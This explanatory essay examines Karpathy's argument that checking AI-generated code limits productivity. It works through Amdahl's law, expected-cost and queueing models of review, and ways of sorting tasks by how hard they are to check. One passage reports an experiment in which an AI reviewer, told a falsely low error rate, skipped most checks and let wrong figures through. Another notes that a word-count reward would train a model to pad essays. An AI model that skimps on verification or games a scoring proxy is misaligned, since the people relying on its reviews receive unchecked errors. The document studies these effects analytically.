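# Karpathy's generate-versus-verify argument: what it costs people to check AI-written code and research

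## What Karpathy argued in 2025 and how he revised it

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code in seconds that would take a programmer hours, but someone still has to check that it is right. According to the generate-versus-verify argument, this checking now limits how fast software work gets done, because AI has sped up writing code but has done little to speed up checking it. The best-known version comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, who presented it in June 2025 and has since revised parts of it.

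"Generation" here means producing a candidate piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a report. "Verification", or checking, means finding out whether the work is correct and fit for its purpose, and a person or a machine can do it. A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of a process. If a team can generate fifty changes a day but check only ten, checking is the bottleneck, and the team can responsibly use only ten changes a day.

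### How a change gets into a program

Programmers keep a shared program in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every past edit. To change the program, a programmer edits a private copy and produces a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, which most tools show in green and red respectively. On a team, the programmer then opens a pull request, a request to merge the change into the shared program. In code review, a colleague reads the diff, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Programmers usually also run tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

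A short diff can take a long time to check. Suppose the sales tax an online shop charges goes up from 7% to 8%. The diff replaces one line, and a reviewer can read it in two seconds. But to approve it, the reviewer has to know what happens when a customer who paid 7% last month asks for a refund tomorrow, and the diff doesn't show that.

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reacts to the results over many steps. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives a short history of such tools. Between 2023 and 2025, people copied short snippets from chatbots into a text editor. Agents then began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files, and today's agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. People who paste in snippets by hand at least see every line, while people who use an agent get a finished and possibly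 very long diff from work that nobody watched.

### The exchange of June 2025

In June 2025 the investor and entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan argued on X that prompting an AI scales but verifying its output does not, because prompting is typing a request and verifying takes much more than typing. In April 2026 he went further on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), arguing that AI lowers the cost of creating things but raises the cost of verifying them. Karpathy's version needs only the weaker premise that checking stayed about as slow as before.

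Vukutu's *Doing and thinking* reprints Karpathy's reply to the June post. Karpathy begins the reply by saying that pretty much all creative work alternates between two modes, generation and discrimination. A painter, for example, makes a brush stroke and then looks for a while to see whether it improved the painting. The terms come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a way of training AI in which two neural networks compete. The generator produces, say, fake photographs of faces, and the discriminator classifies photographs as real or fake. Training uses the discriminator's verdicts to improve the generator, whose better fakes then help train the discriminator.

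Karpathy said that in coding, language models had made generation almost instant but had done very little to help with discrimination. A person still has to study the results and decide whether they are good, which he said takes more effort for text and audio than for images. His main complaint about the models of the time was therefore that they returned far too much code per request, at any level of complexity, even though a person had to read it. He wanted them to help split a problem into small steps that a person could verify one at a time.

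Karpathy ended the reply by saying that non-coders' biggest misunderstanding about coding is probably that it consists of writing code. He said it is mostly staring at code, holding it in working memory, pacing back and forth, and thinking through the edge cases (the unusual inputs on which a program might fail). He concluded that if this takes most of the time and only the writing gets faster, the overall speed of coding won't improve. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole job speeds up when one part of it does.

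The argument depends heavily on the phrase "most of the time", which Karpathy based on experience, not measurement. The staring may not all be checking, either. A programmer who stares at half-written code is partly looking for mistakes and partly deciding what to build next, and an AI might take over some of the deciding. But programmers come to understand a function as they write it by hand, and someone who gets the same function from a model has to build that understanding from scratch. So the share of time that went to "discrimination" before AI is an unreliable guide to the share afterwards, which could be higher or lower.

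### Small diffs and a short leash

The same month, Karpathy turned the complaint into advice in *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025), a talk to students and founders at AI Startup School in San Francisco. He said that people now cooperate with AI, and that usually the AI generates and the human verifies. He argued that this loop should run as fast as possible, and proposed achieving this by speeding up verification and keeping the AI "on the leash".

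Karpathy recommended visual interfaces to speed up checking, because people take in pictures with much less effort than text. His example was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, which shows a proposed change as a red-and-green diff that the user accepts or rejects with a keystroke. He also praised the search tool Perplexity for citing its sources so that users can inspect them.

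The leash limits how much output arrives at once. A 1,000-line diff was no use to Karpathy, even though it came out instantly, because he still had to make sure that it did the right thing, introduced no bugs and opened no security holes. "I'm still the bottleneck," he said. In his own work he went in small increments, one concrete thing at a time. He also advised spending longer on the prompt. A few more minutes there can save a round of checking, because a vague request tends to produce something the user didn't want, and the user then has to ask and check again.

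He had a similar plan for teaching. He thought asking a chatbot to "teach me physics" doesn't work because the AI goes off track. He preferred two separate applications, one that helps a teacher create a course and one that serves it to students. A person can audit the course that passes between them. Although Karpathy didn't put it this way, this also means less checking per student, since a teacher can check the course once and many students can use it.

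Karpathy also said products should have an autonomy slider, a setting for how much the AI may do before a person looks. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, collected the slides and lists the positions in Cursor. At the low end, the Tab key completes the line the programmer is typing. Further along, separate keyboard shortcuts let the model rewrite a selected chunk, rewrite the file, or work as an agent on the entire repository. The user picks a position based on how difficult the task is. In the June argument's terms, the slider sets how much work a person has to verify at once.

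Karpathy's caution came partly from his years working on self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took him on a drive of about 30 minutes around Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. He thought self-driving was imminent, but twelve years later engineers were still working on it. One of the slides that Wang collected describes a demo as "works.any()" and a product as "works.all()". One successful run is enough for a demo, but a product has to succeed on every run, which is far harder to establish. He therefore preferred partial autonomy in 2025, and said this would be the decade of agents when others were announcing the year of agents.

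One of Karpathy's own examples in the June 2025 talk does not fit well with his division of work into generating and verifying. He had built MenuGen, a web app that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates pictures of the dishes. The code ran on his laptop within a few hours. He then spent another week on logins, payments, a domain name and deployment, almost all of it clicking through other companies' websites. The slowest part of the project was therefore neither writing code nor checking it, but a third kind of work that the argument leaves out.

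### Vibe coding, and the October 2025 interview

MenuGen was also an example of vibe coding, a term Karpathy had coined in February 2025. Software developer Simon Willison's blog page *31 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”* reproduces the original post. In it, Karpathy described accepting every change without reading the diffs and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond his usual comprehension, but he thought the approach was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

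Vibe coding is programming in which a person skips most of the verification and checks only roughly whether the program seems to run. This removes the bottleneck, but the person no longer knows whether the code is right. Many people soon used the term for any programming with AI, and Willison objected that code a person has reviewed, tested and understood does not qualify, even if a model wrote every line. Karpathy answered in March 2025 that he rarely went "full out" himself. More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. His June argument was therefore consistent with his earlier view of vibe coding, which he had always kept for work where a hidden mistake does little harm.

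Karpathy sounded more sceptical of agents in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He sorted programmers into those who reject language models altogether, those who write much of the code themselves with autocomplete, and those who hand whole tasks to an agent. He put himself in the middle group. He had just spent just over a month on nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot, and agents had been little help with it.

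His main example comes from nanochat, which trains a model on eight graphics processors at once. The processors have to combine their results at every step. Programmers usually use a ready-made component of the PyTorch library for this, but Karpathy had written his own shorter routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also called outdated functions and added error handling that he didn't need. He told Patel that he could clean it all up, but then the exercise was not worth it.

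This problem differs from the one in June, which was that code came out fast but was slow to read. Here, the reader often rejected the code, and rejected code takes time to check too. If half of an agent's changes fail review, a person does roughly two checks for each change accepted, not counting repairs. Karpathy also found that describing a change in English took too much typing. Going to the right spot in the file and typing the first few letters gave the autocomplete more information in less time.

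He made some exceptions. He let a model write part of a report generator, since this was routine code and nothing critical depended on it. He also did some vibe coding when he rewrote nanochat's tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes) in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. He already had tests and a Python version that he fully understood, so he could easily check whether the Rust code behaved the same way. This spared him much of the line-by-line reading that his June posts had treated as unavoidable.

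### The shift of December 2025

Two months later, in December 2025, Karpathy went from about 80% manual coding to about 80% agent coding, according to his notes from January 2026. He also described those weeks at Sequoia Ascent 2026, a venture capital firm's event for founders. In the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he recalled that he was on a break and had time to try the latest models, and that the chunks of code "just came out fine". He kept asking for more, which also came out fine, and he could not remember the last time he had corrected one.

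Checking a line of code had not become any faster since Karpathy's June argument, but he was finding fewer mistakes, so he trusted the agents with larger pieces. That does reduce the work of verification, because fewer candidates are rejected and perhaps because he checked less altogether. It's hard to tell from his account how much each contributed. "I never had to correct it" can mean that he read everything and found it good, or that he had largely stopped looking. Much of this was on side projects in a holiday period, where a missed bug hurts nobody. Because this is one very skilled programmer's report about his own habits, it is good evidence that the tools had improved a great deal but weak evidence about how many errors remained.

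Karpathy's January advice supports the same conclusion. He still told readers to watch agents closely, even though most of the work had shifted from typing code to delegating it.

By the time of the Sequoia event, Karpathy was calling the supervised version agentic engineering. He distinguished it from vibe coding, which raises the floor by letting almost anyone make software, whereas agentic engineering raises the ceiling. It is the professional work of coordinating fallible agents without losing correctness, security or maintainability. This wording comes from a summary that Karpathy had a language model write from his posts and the recording. He read it and found no glaring mistakes. An agentic engineer writes specifications, supervises plans, inspects diffs, writes tests, builds evaluation loops and manages what the agents have permission to touch. Most of that list is verification or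 preparation for it. Compared with June 2025, a good part of the effort has moved from checking individual diffs to writing specifications beforehand and building tests around the code.

Karpathy again took his example from MenuGen. An agent had written code to credit payments to users, and it matched purchases in the payment service Stripe to Google accounts by email address. But a customer may use one address to pay and another to log in, and then the code fails to credit their account. He concluded that a person with some product and engineering judgment has to insist on a permanent ID for each user. An automatic test could have caught the bug, but only if somebody had thought to write one in which the two addresses differ, which would have required noticing the problem first.

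Karpathy's employer is relevant to his more recent praise of particular models. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on pretraining, the large training runs that give Claude its basic knowledge and abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). His job includes starting a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. In July, after X users noticed that he had removed Anthropic from his profile, he denied having left, according to Yu Lei's *社交媒体删除Anthropic工作简介引发离职猜测，卡帕西回应* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng. Later news coverage does not report that he has left.

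Karpathy's 2025 posts and interviews and his January 2026 notes all predate his move to Anthropic. The Sequoia conversation seems to as well, since the host introduced him through Eureka Labs, his education company, and did not mention Anthropic. He commented on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three weeks into the job. In that post, which Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”* reproduces, he wrote that working software now increasingly "comes out on a tap" and that his own appetite for it was growing. He listed a test suite ten times the size among the things one could now simply ask for. He was writing about his employer's product, but read against the June 2025 reply, the post also suggests that some of the new abundance could go into checking.

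### Two claims about verification

At the Sequoia event Karpathy also presented a broader claim from his late 2025 essay *Verifiability*. He said that traditional computers automate what a programmer can specify in code, while the latest language models "can automate what you can verify". This claim is separate from his June 2025 argument, though people often treat it as a shorter version of the same one, and one can be true without the other.

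The June argument, which we can call the bottleneck claim, is that the time people need for checking limits how much AI output they can use. The later argument is a training claim, that AI becomes good at tasks where a machine can easily score attempts. It rests on reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use to train their models. A model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic checker scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task therefore has to be one that a computer can reset, repeat and reward. Code qualifies, because tests pass or fail and programs run or crash. Much of mathematics also qualifies. In Karpathy's later project autoresearch, an agent tries out changes to a training program and uses this kind of score to evaluate them.

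Karpathy borrowed from GANs, which may have helped blur the two claims. In a GAN, the discriminator judges the generator's output, and its judgments also train the generator. In his June 2025 reply, he used only the judging part. A person who reviews a diff improves that piece of code but doesn't change the model. In the training claim, an automatic checker takes the discriminator's place, and its judgments also train the model.

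Web design shows how the claims can diverge. Most people can see at a glance whether a page looks right, so human checking hardly limits the use of AI there. But it is difficult to write a program that scores how a page looks, so the training claim implies slower progress. MenuGen's payment code shows the opposite pattern. Coding is among models' best-trained skills because of automatic tests, but catching the mistake still required somebody to think about how customers behave.

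For programming as a whole, the two claims are in tension. Automatic scoring makes models better at code, and better models produce more of it, so people have more to check. But the kind of test used to score models in training can also reduce how much code a person has to read, as it did with the Rust tokenizer. Which effect is larger depends on how much of "correct and fit for its purpose" the tests cover. They covered much of it for the tokenizer, where the old version defined the right answer, and very little for the payments.

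Karpathy has since qualified the training claim. He said at Sequoia that models don't improve at a task just because machines can score it; AI companies also have to put effort and data into it. GPT-4 got better at chess, and he thought this might be because OpenAI had included much more chess in the training data. He has not refined the bottleneck claim in a comparable way, though his own habits have changed. The two claims also need different evidence. Rising scores on coding benchmarks support the training claim, but they don't show how long a reviewer needs for the next pull request. Measuring that requires timing people at work, including the time they spend on code they end up throwing away.

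## How much time is saved when only the writing gets faster

When Karpathy cited Amdahl's law in June 2025, he put no numbers into it. The computer architect Gene Amdahl had made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, and the rest takes as long as before. The same goes for any job in which one part gets faster:

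speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part is now.

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time spent on a programming task and checking it takes the other 70%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole task goes 1.37 times faster. If the writing becomes instant, the speedup is 1/0.7, or 1.43. Making the writing more than ten times faster therefore adds little.

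Even the 1.43 speedup holds only if checking takes no longer than before. If reading unfamiliar code makes checking take 50% longer, checking alone takes 5% longer than the whole task did without AI. The gain disappears once checking takes 43% longer. In general, if writing was a fraction p of the job, the time for the rest can grow by a fraction p/(1 − p) before the gain is gone. If writing was half the job, the time for the rest could double.

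Zihao Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives a similar example for chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing a design and a tool makes that 20 times faster, they finish only 1.235 times faster overall. The 20% is illustrative. Wang also warns that real projects don't always run one step after another. An engineer can review one change while an agent writes the next, and a draft that comes out sooner saves no time if it waits for the same review slot. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) reports an Amdahl effect in a large organisation, where even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brings only modest gains across the whole development process.

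The law's limit on the gain from AI depends on p, so the gain need not be small. Agents now also search code, run programs and fix bugs, and any time this saves people counts towards p. At p = 90%, the maximum speedup is a factor of ten.

### A calculation with measured review times

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI models and experienced professionals do the same tasks from a range of occupations, and expert graders compare the results. On a set of 220 tasks, professionals estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's work. GPT-5 did the tasks 90 times faster than the professionals.

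OpenAI's researchers then calculated the saving for a professional who asks the model for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. They counted a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to the human's work, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The professional spends about 4.5 minutes waiting for the draft, 109 minutes reviewing it and an average of 246 minutes redoing the work (61% of the 404 minutes the task takes by hand). The total is 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises the speedup to 1.39. The older GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times faster than the professionals, but graders preferred them only 12.5% of the time, so using it for a single draft would have made the professionals slower (0.87). Graders have to prefer a model's drafts about 28% of the time before the single-draft method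 saves any time.

The 1.12 speedup is probably too low, because many of GPT-5's losing drafts were usable. When other experts looked at them again, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates an upper limit of 3.56 by assuming that a failed draft takes no time to fix. Newer models should do better than GPT-5, which would bring the speedup closer to this limit but hardly raise the limit itself. Even a perfect, instant draft would give a speedup of only 404/109, or 3.7, unless the review got faster too. The 109 minutes come from graders working on a benchmark, though, and a professional checking a draft for their own use may need more or less time.

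### When checking is worth its cost

The GDPval calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every bad draft. To decide whether to delegate a task, and whether to read the result, one also has to count the errors that get through:

expected cost = M + V + (1 − q)[dH + (1 − d)L]

M is the cost of prompting and waiting, and V is the cost of checking. The output is right with probability q. If it is wrong, the checker catches the error with probability d and does the task by hand at cost H. Otherwise the error causes a loss L. The expected cost is therefore M + V + (1 − q)[dH + (1 − d)L]. With d = 1, this is OpenAI's single-draft formula. For someone who doesn't read the output, V and d are both 0, so the expected cost is M + (1 − q)L.

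Take a task that needs 100 minutes by hand. Prompting costs next to nothing, checking takes 25 minutes, the model is right 80% of the time, and the checker catches 90% of errors. The expected costs in minutes are then:

| Loss from a missed error | Do it by hand | Delegate and check | Delegate, don't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| 500 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 200 |
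| 5,000 | 100 | 143 | 1,000 |

Checking is clearly worth it if a missed error would lose you 1,000 minutes. If it would lose you only 100, reading the code is a waste of time, because the rework after catching an error also takes 100 minutes. Vibe coding a weekend project can therefore be rational, even when one program in five is wrong.

More generally, checking saves time on average when V is less than (1 − q) × d × (L − H). Here (1 − q) × d is the chance that the check finds an error, and L − H is the time saved by finding it. In this example, it is best not to read the output if a missed error would waste less than about 239 minutes, to delegate and check if it would waste between 239 and 2,850 minutes, and to do the task by hand if it would waste more. The 2,850-minute threshold assumes that people make no mistakes when they do the task by hand. If they get 2% of tasks wrong, it rises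 to almost 16,000 minutes.

The threshold also moves when models improve. If a missed error loses 1,000 minutes, not reading takes less time on average once the model is right about 97% of the time. This may be part of what happened to Karpathy in December 2025. More errors can then get through than before. With a model that is right 80% of the time and a careful reader, 2% of tasks end with a missed error, compared with 3% for a model that is right 97% of the time and no reader. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a related effect from a more general model, in which a better AI can lead some workers to delegate so much that their employer ends up worse off.

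Their model separates the worker's losses from the employer's, which matters because the person who skips the check often doesn't bear the consequences of the error. Suppose a missed bug takes up 1,000 minutes of a company's time, but only 100 of them fall on the programmer who merged the code. The programmer expects to lose 45 minutes by reading the code and 20 by not reading it, so doesn't read it. The company then loses an expected 200 minutes instead of 63. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or overconfident. Huang and colleagues also show that behaviour changes abruptly, so a small difference in how well a worker spots errors can decide whether they check. The example has a similar jump at a loss of 239 minutes, where both choices take the same expected time but not checking lets through ten times as many errors.

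The size of the request matters too, because a longer piece of work has more places to go wrong. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that if each step of an agent's work is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps is entirely right only 36.6% of the time. Someone who wants each stretch between checks to be entirely right at least 80% of the time has to check every 22 steps, which puts a number on Karpathy's short leash. If agents improve to 99.9% per step, the interval grows to 223 steps. Agents that run tests and fix their own mistakes can go longer between checks, because their errors don't simply accumulate.

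### How long to look

So far V and d have been fixed numbers, but a reviewer can choose how long to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute finds less than the one before. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. If 10% of drafts are wrong, it is best to check each one for about 12 minutes, and if 1% are wrong, for less than one minute. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Until the model's own error rate falls below that level, a better model saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate. The share is exactly the same in both cases because of how the search is assumed to slow down, and under other assumptions it would change somewhat.

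In this model, a reviewer who believes that drafts are wrong only one-tenth as often as they are can finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but lose 33 minutes overall once you count the extra missed errors.

Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in short financial briefs against company filings. The prompt told it to count a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the prompt gave an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 10% and above, it checked every line. Lijo then had it review drafts of which 30% were wrong, while the prompt put the rate at 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. By the prompt's figures,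 the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 to missed errors. The experiment shows that an AI reviewer will do the arithmetic in its instructions and can miss many errors if the error rate it is given is far too low, but it gives little evidence about what people would do.

### Many agents, one reviewer

When a team's coding agents share one human reviewer, the reviewer's time also limits how much the team can finish. If a review takes half an hour, the reviewer gets through 16 changes in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. If the reviewer accepts 80% of them, the team merges about 13 a day. If extra agents bring in weaker work and the acceptance rate drops to 50%, the team merges only eight. Generating more changes can therefore reduce how much a team finishes, unless something filters out the weak ones before they reach the reviewer.

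Delays become a problem before the reviewer runs out of time. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random, review times vary at random, and one person reviews the changes in order. The average wait before a review begins is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ (rho) is the reviewer's load, the share of their available time that incoming changes take up. At 80% load the wait is four review times, or two hours in this example. At 95% it is 19 review times, or nine and a half hours. Going from 80% to 95% load takes only 19% more changes. With 25% more, the load reaches 100% and the queue keeps growing for as long as changes keep arriving at that rate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a much larger increase at one company, where pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold.

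The wait also depends on how much task lengths vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, multiply the simple formula by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of task lengths divided by their mean. In their invented example, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks later come back with an error that takes more than two extra hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but task lengths vary far more. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes, even though the average task is shorter. If the team would be busy 90% of the time without AI, the time saved outweighs the added variation, and the wait drops from about five hours to about three. With these inputs, AI shortens the wait only for a team that would otherwise be busy more than 76% of the time.

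However fast AI writes drafts, it reduces the load on an overworked team only if reviewing its output and doing the expected rework take less human time than doing the tasks by hand.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a busy reviewer has good reason to check less, because each minute spent on one change delays all the others in the queue. The chance of catching an error, d, would then fall just when the agents produce most. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, found some sign of this. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, though the changes stayed about the same size. Some of these reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good. We can't distinguish that from carelessness using approval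 rates alone, because nobody counted the errors they missed.

### If people attempt more

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. Programmers with AI seem to do the same. In the June 2026 post about his growing demand for software, which Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. His examples include dashboards, visualisations and single-use apps, most of which nobody would have written by hand.

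Amdahl's law assumes a fixed workload, so it leaves out the value of work that people take on only because AI makes it faster. Suppose a dashboard would save its owner 60 minutes. Building it by hand would take 100 minutes, which isn't worthwhile, but having AI write it and using the code unread would take an expected 20, for a net gain of 40. Comparing the two building times overstates the gain at 80 minutes, because the owner would never have spent 100 minutes on the dashboard.

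The size of this effect is less clear. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) sorts what developers say AI has unlocked for them. Doing the same tasks faster makes up 45.0% of the tally, and doing tasks they could have done before but never started makes up 12.7%. The tally measures how often each benefit came up, not how much it was worth, and one new tool can matter more than many small tasks finished sooner.

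But Gustafson's reply works for computers because, as the problem grows, the part that doesn't speed up stays roughly the same size. Starting a weather simulation takes about as long for a detailed forecast as for a rough one, whereas twice as much code usually takes twice as much reading to check. If 70% of a programmer's day goes into checking and the writing becomes instant, the programmer can finish the same work in 70% of the time or do 1.43 times as much in a full day, so the limit on the speedup is the same whether or not the workload grows. The objection therefore holds for work that needs little checking, such as the dashboard, but largely fails where each additional piece needs as careful a reading as the last. A team could run hundreds of quick experiments that it would never have tried before and still be no faster at changing its payment system.

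Liang argues more generally that human effort in specifying, checking and correcting grows in proportion to the task, and that better agents make the proportion smaller without changing the pattern. Liang admits that this nearly restates the assumptions, which already make each part grow with the task. The assumption about checking is the easiest to break. When tests or a proof checker can judge the whole output, a person may need about as long to check a large result as a small one, in which case Gustafson's reply works after all.

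### What the formulas leave open

The inputs to these formulas have to be measured, and some are much harder to measure than others. A stopwatch is enough for H, M, V and the reviewer's load. Estimating p requires knowing how programmers divided their time before they used AI, and measuring the extra time for reading unfamiliar code requires comparing the two ways of working.

Estimating q requires an independent check of finished work, and more work has to be checked when errors are rare. In Lijo's example, an AI's drafts aren't worth checking if fewer than 0.85% of them contain errors. To establish that with just 95% confidence, somebody has to check 352 drafts in a row and find nothing wrong. Measuring d also requires knowing which errors the reviewer missed. Researchers can plant errors for this purpose, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

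The loss L is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI's researchers note that their calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, and Lijo doesn't measure the loss from a missed error either. An average taken from past errors can mislead when rare errors cause most of the loss. Suppose that one missed error in a thousand wastes a million minutes, about eight years of one person's work, and the others waste none. The average loss is then 1,000 minutes, and reading the code in the worked example is well worth the time. But a team that had missed 500 errors would more likely than not have never had a million-minute error, in which case it would estimate L as zero from its records.

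## Sorting tasks by how hard they are to check

The effort a check takes and the number of errors it catches depend on the task. A person can reject a bad logo in a second but may need a week to find the gap in a proof. Several people have tried to sort tasks by how hard they are to check, but they don't all use the same measure. Some go by how long a person needs, others by whether a computer can do the scoring, and a task can be easy by one measure and hard by the other.

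### Pictures, text and sound

In the June 2025 reply that Vukutu reprints, Karpathy sorted work by its format. He considered images by far the easiest to judge, because the brain processes a whole picture quickly. Teams that build image generators can lay out large grids of images and see which ones are better. Text is much harder. People can skim it, but they have to read it to judge it, and with code they also have to reason, since a single wrong character can change what a program does. He thought audio might be harder still, because people have to listen in real time and can't play twenty recordings at once.

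Karpathy has kept to this view. *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* (Pike, 2026) quotes a newer post in which Karpathy estimates that about a third of the brain is a parallel processor for vision and says that people prefer to talk to an AI and get visuals back.

The ranking describes how fast people take in information, which is only part of checking. A bar chart takes a second to read, but it doesn't show whether somebody added up the sales figures correctly. An architect's drawing is also an image, but finding out whether the beam will hold takes a calculation. So the ranking works best for things that are right if they look right, such as a logo. It also leaves out that you can often change the format. A transcript turns an hour of audio into text that you can skim, though you lose the tone of voice.

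### Checking effort compared with making effort

Another way to sort tasks is by the ratio of the effort of checking to the effort of making. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples from across the range in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, so its ratio is well below one. Adding two 900-digit numbers has a ratio of about one, because the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. The same is true of some data-processing scripts, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. Proposing that everyone should eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether the diet is good for people takes years, so the ratio is far above one.

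The ratio of checking time to production time depends on who produces the work. In the GDPval benchmark, graders took 109 minutes to assess work that professionals needed 404 minutes to make, a ratio of 0.27. GPT-5 made its drafts in about 4.5 minutes, which gives a ratio of 24. The first ratio is the one that matters to a professional deciding whether to delegate a task, while the second shows how quickly unread drafts can pile up.

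The ratio also depends on whether the work passes. A referee can reject a 40-page proof on page two, but has to read all 40 pages to accept it. Checking a piece therefore takes longer on average as the work improves, because fewer pieces fail early.

Wei's most debatable example is Instagram. Engineers spent years building it, and Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether such a website works. A layperson can see whether photos load, but wouldn't notice if the site exposed private messages, or if it credited payments by email address, as the agent's code for Karpathy's menu app did. The ratio is tiny for errors that show on the screen and much larger for the rest. Two ratios are comparable only if both checks catch about the same share of errors, and people who quote them rarely say what that share is.

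Preparation can lower the ratio. Wei points out that anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and that good test cases similarly make a coding exercise easy to check. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is useful, but a correct answer may not be on it. Preparation also takes time. If writing the tests takes ten hours and reading one candidate solution takes one hour, the tests start to save time with the eleventh candidate, assuming they catch as many errors as a reader would. This is one reason automatic checking suits AI training, where a model may make thousands of attempts at the same problem.

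### What a machine can score

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy proposed a way to predict which tasks AI will automate, based on automatic scoring rather than human checking. In the 1980s, he wrote, you could have predicted which jobs computers would take over by looking for work that follows fixed rules, such as typing and bookkeeping, because a programmer could write those rules in code. Neural networks learn from an objective instead, so the question now is how far a model can practise the task. The practice environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

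Chess easily meets all three conditions, but merging two companies meets none of them, because nobody can undo the merger and try again, one attempt takes a year or more, and no program can score the result. Karpathy wrote that progress on tasks like this has to come from weaker methods such as imitation, or from generalisation, where a skill learned on one kind of task carries over to another. He expected models to improve rapidly at maths, code and puzzles with correct answers, possibly surpassing the best experts, and to lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that need context and common sense. He and others call the result a jagged frontier, with models that are superb at some things and oddly poor at others.

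Wei makes nearly the same claim under the name "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. (Wei calls the two "proportional", which is loose, since nobody has measured either quantity.) Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
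4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly better score.

Wei's fourth property covers a case that Karpathy's test misses. Scoring essays by word count is resettable, efficient and rewardable, so it passes Karpathy's test, but a model trained on those scores would learn to write long essays. Karpathy's test also requires that a task be resettable, which Wei's list does not. Whether a patient survived an operation is clear and takes seconds to check, but a surgeon can't reset the patient and operate again.

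Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one is a problem with all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, works on problems of this kind. Wei notes that such a system may tailor itself completely to one problem. That would be a fault in ordinary machine learning, where a model should also do well on problems it hasn't seen, but someone who wants the smallest hexagon only needs to find it once.

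### Eight tasks on two scales

How long a task takes a person to check and how well it can be checked automatically are different scales, so it helps to place tasks on both. The placements here are judgments, not measurements. An AI reviewer can give an opinion on any of the eight tasks, but the columns cover only automatic checks reliable enough that nobody has to repeat them.

| Time a person needs to check it | A machine can check nearly all of it | A machine can check part of it | A machine can check very little of it |
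|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Sorting function | Medical summary (if the checker treated the patient) | Logo |
| Hours to weeks | Formal proof | Payment system; literature review | Informal proof |
| Months to years | | | Research agenda |

A sorting function, which puts a list in order, is easy to write and to check. A short program can confirm, for thousands of random lists, that the output is in order and still contains the same items. Both tasks are hard for a research agenda. An experienced scientist can tell in an afternoon whether an agenda is plausible, but people mostly learn whether it was right by carrying it out.

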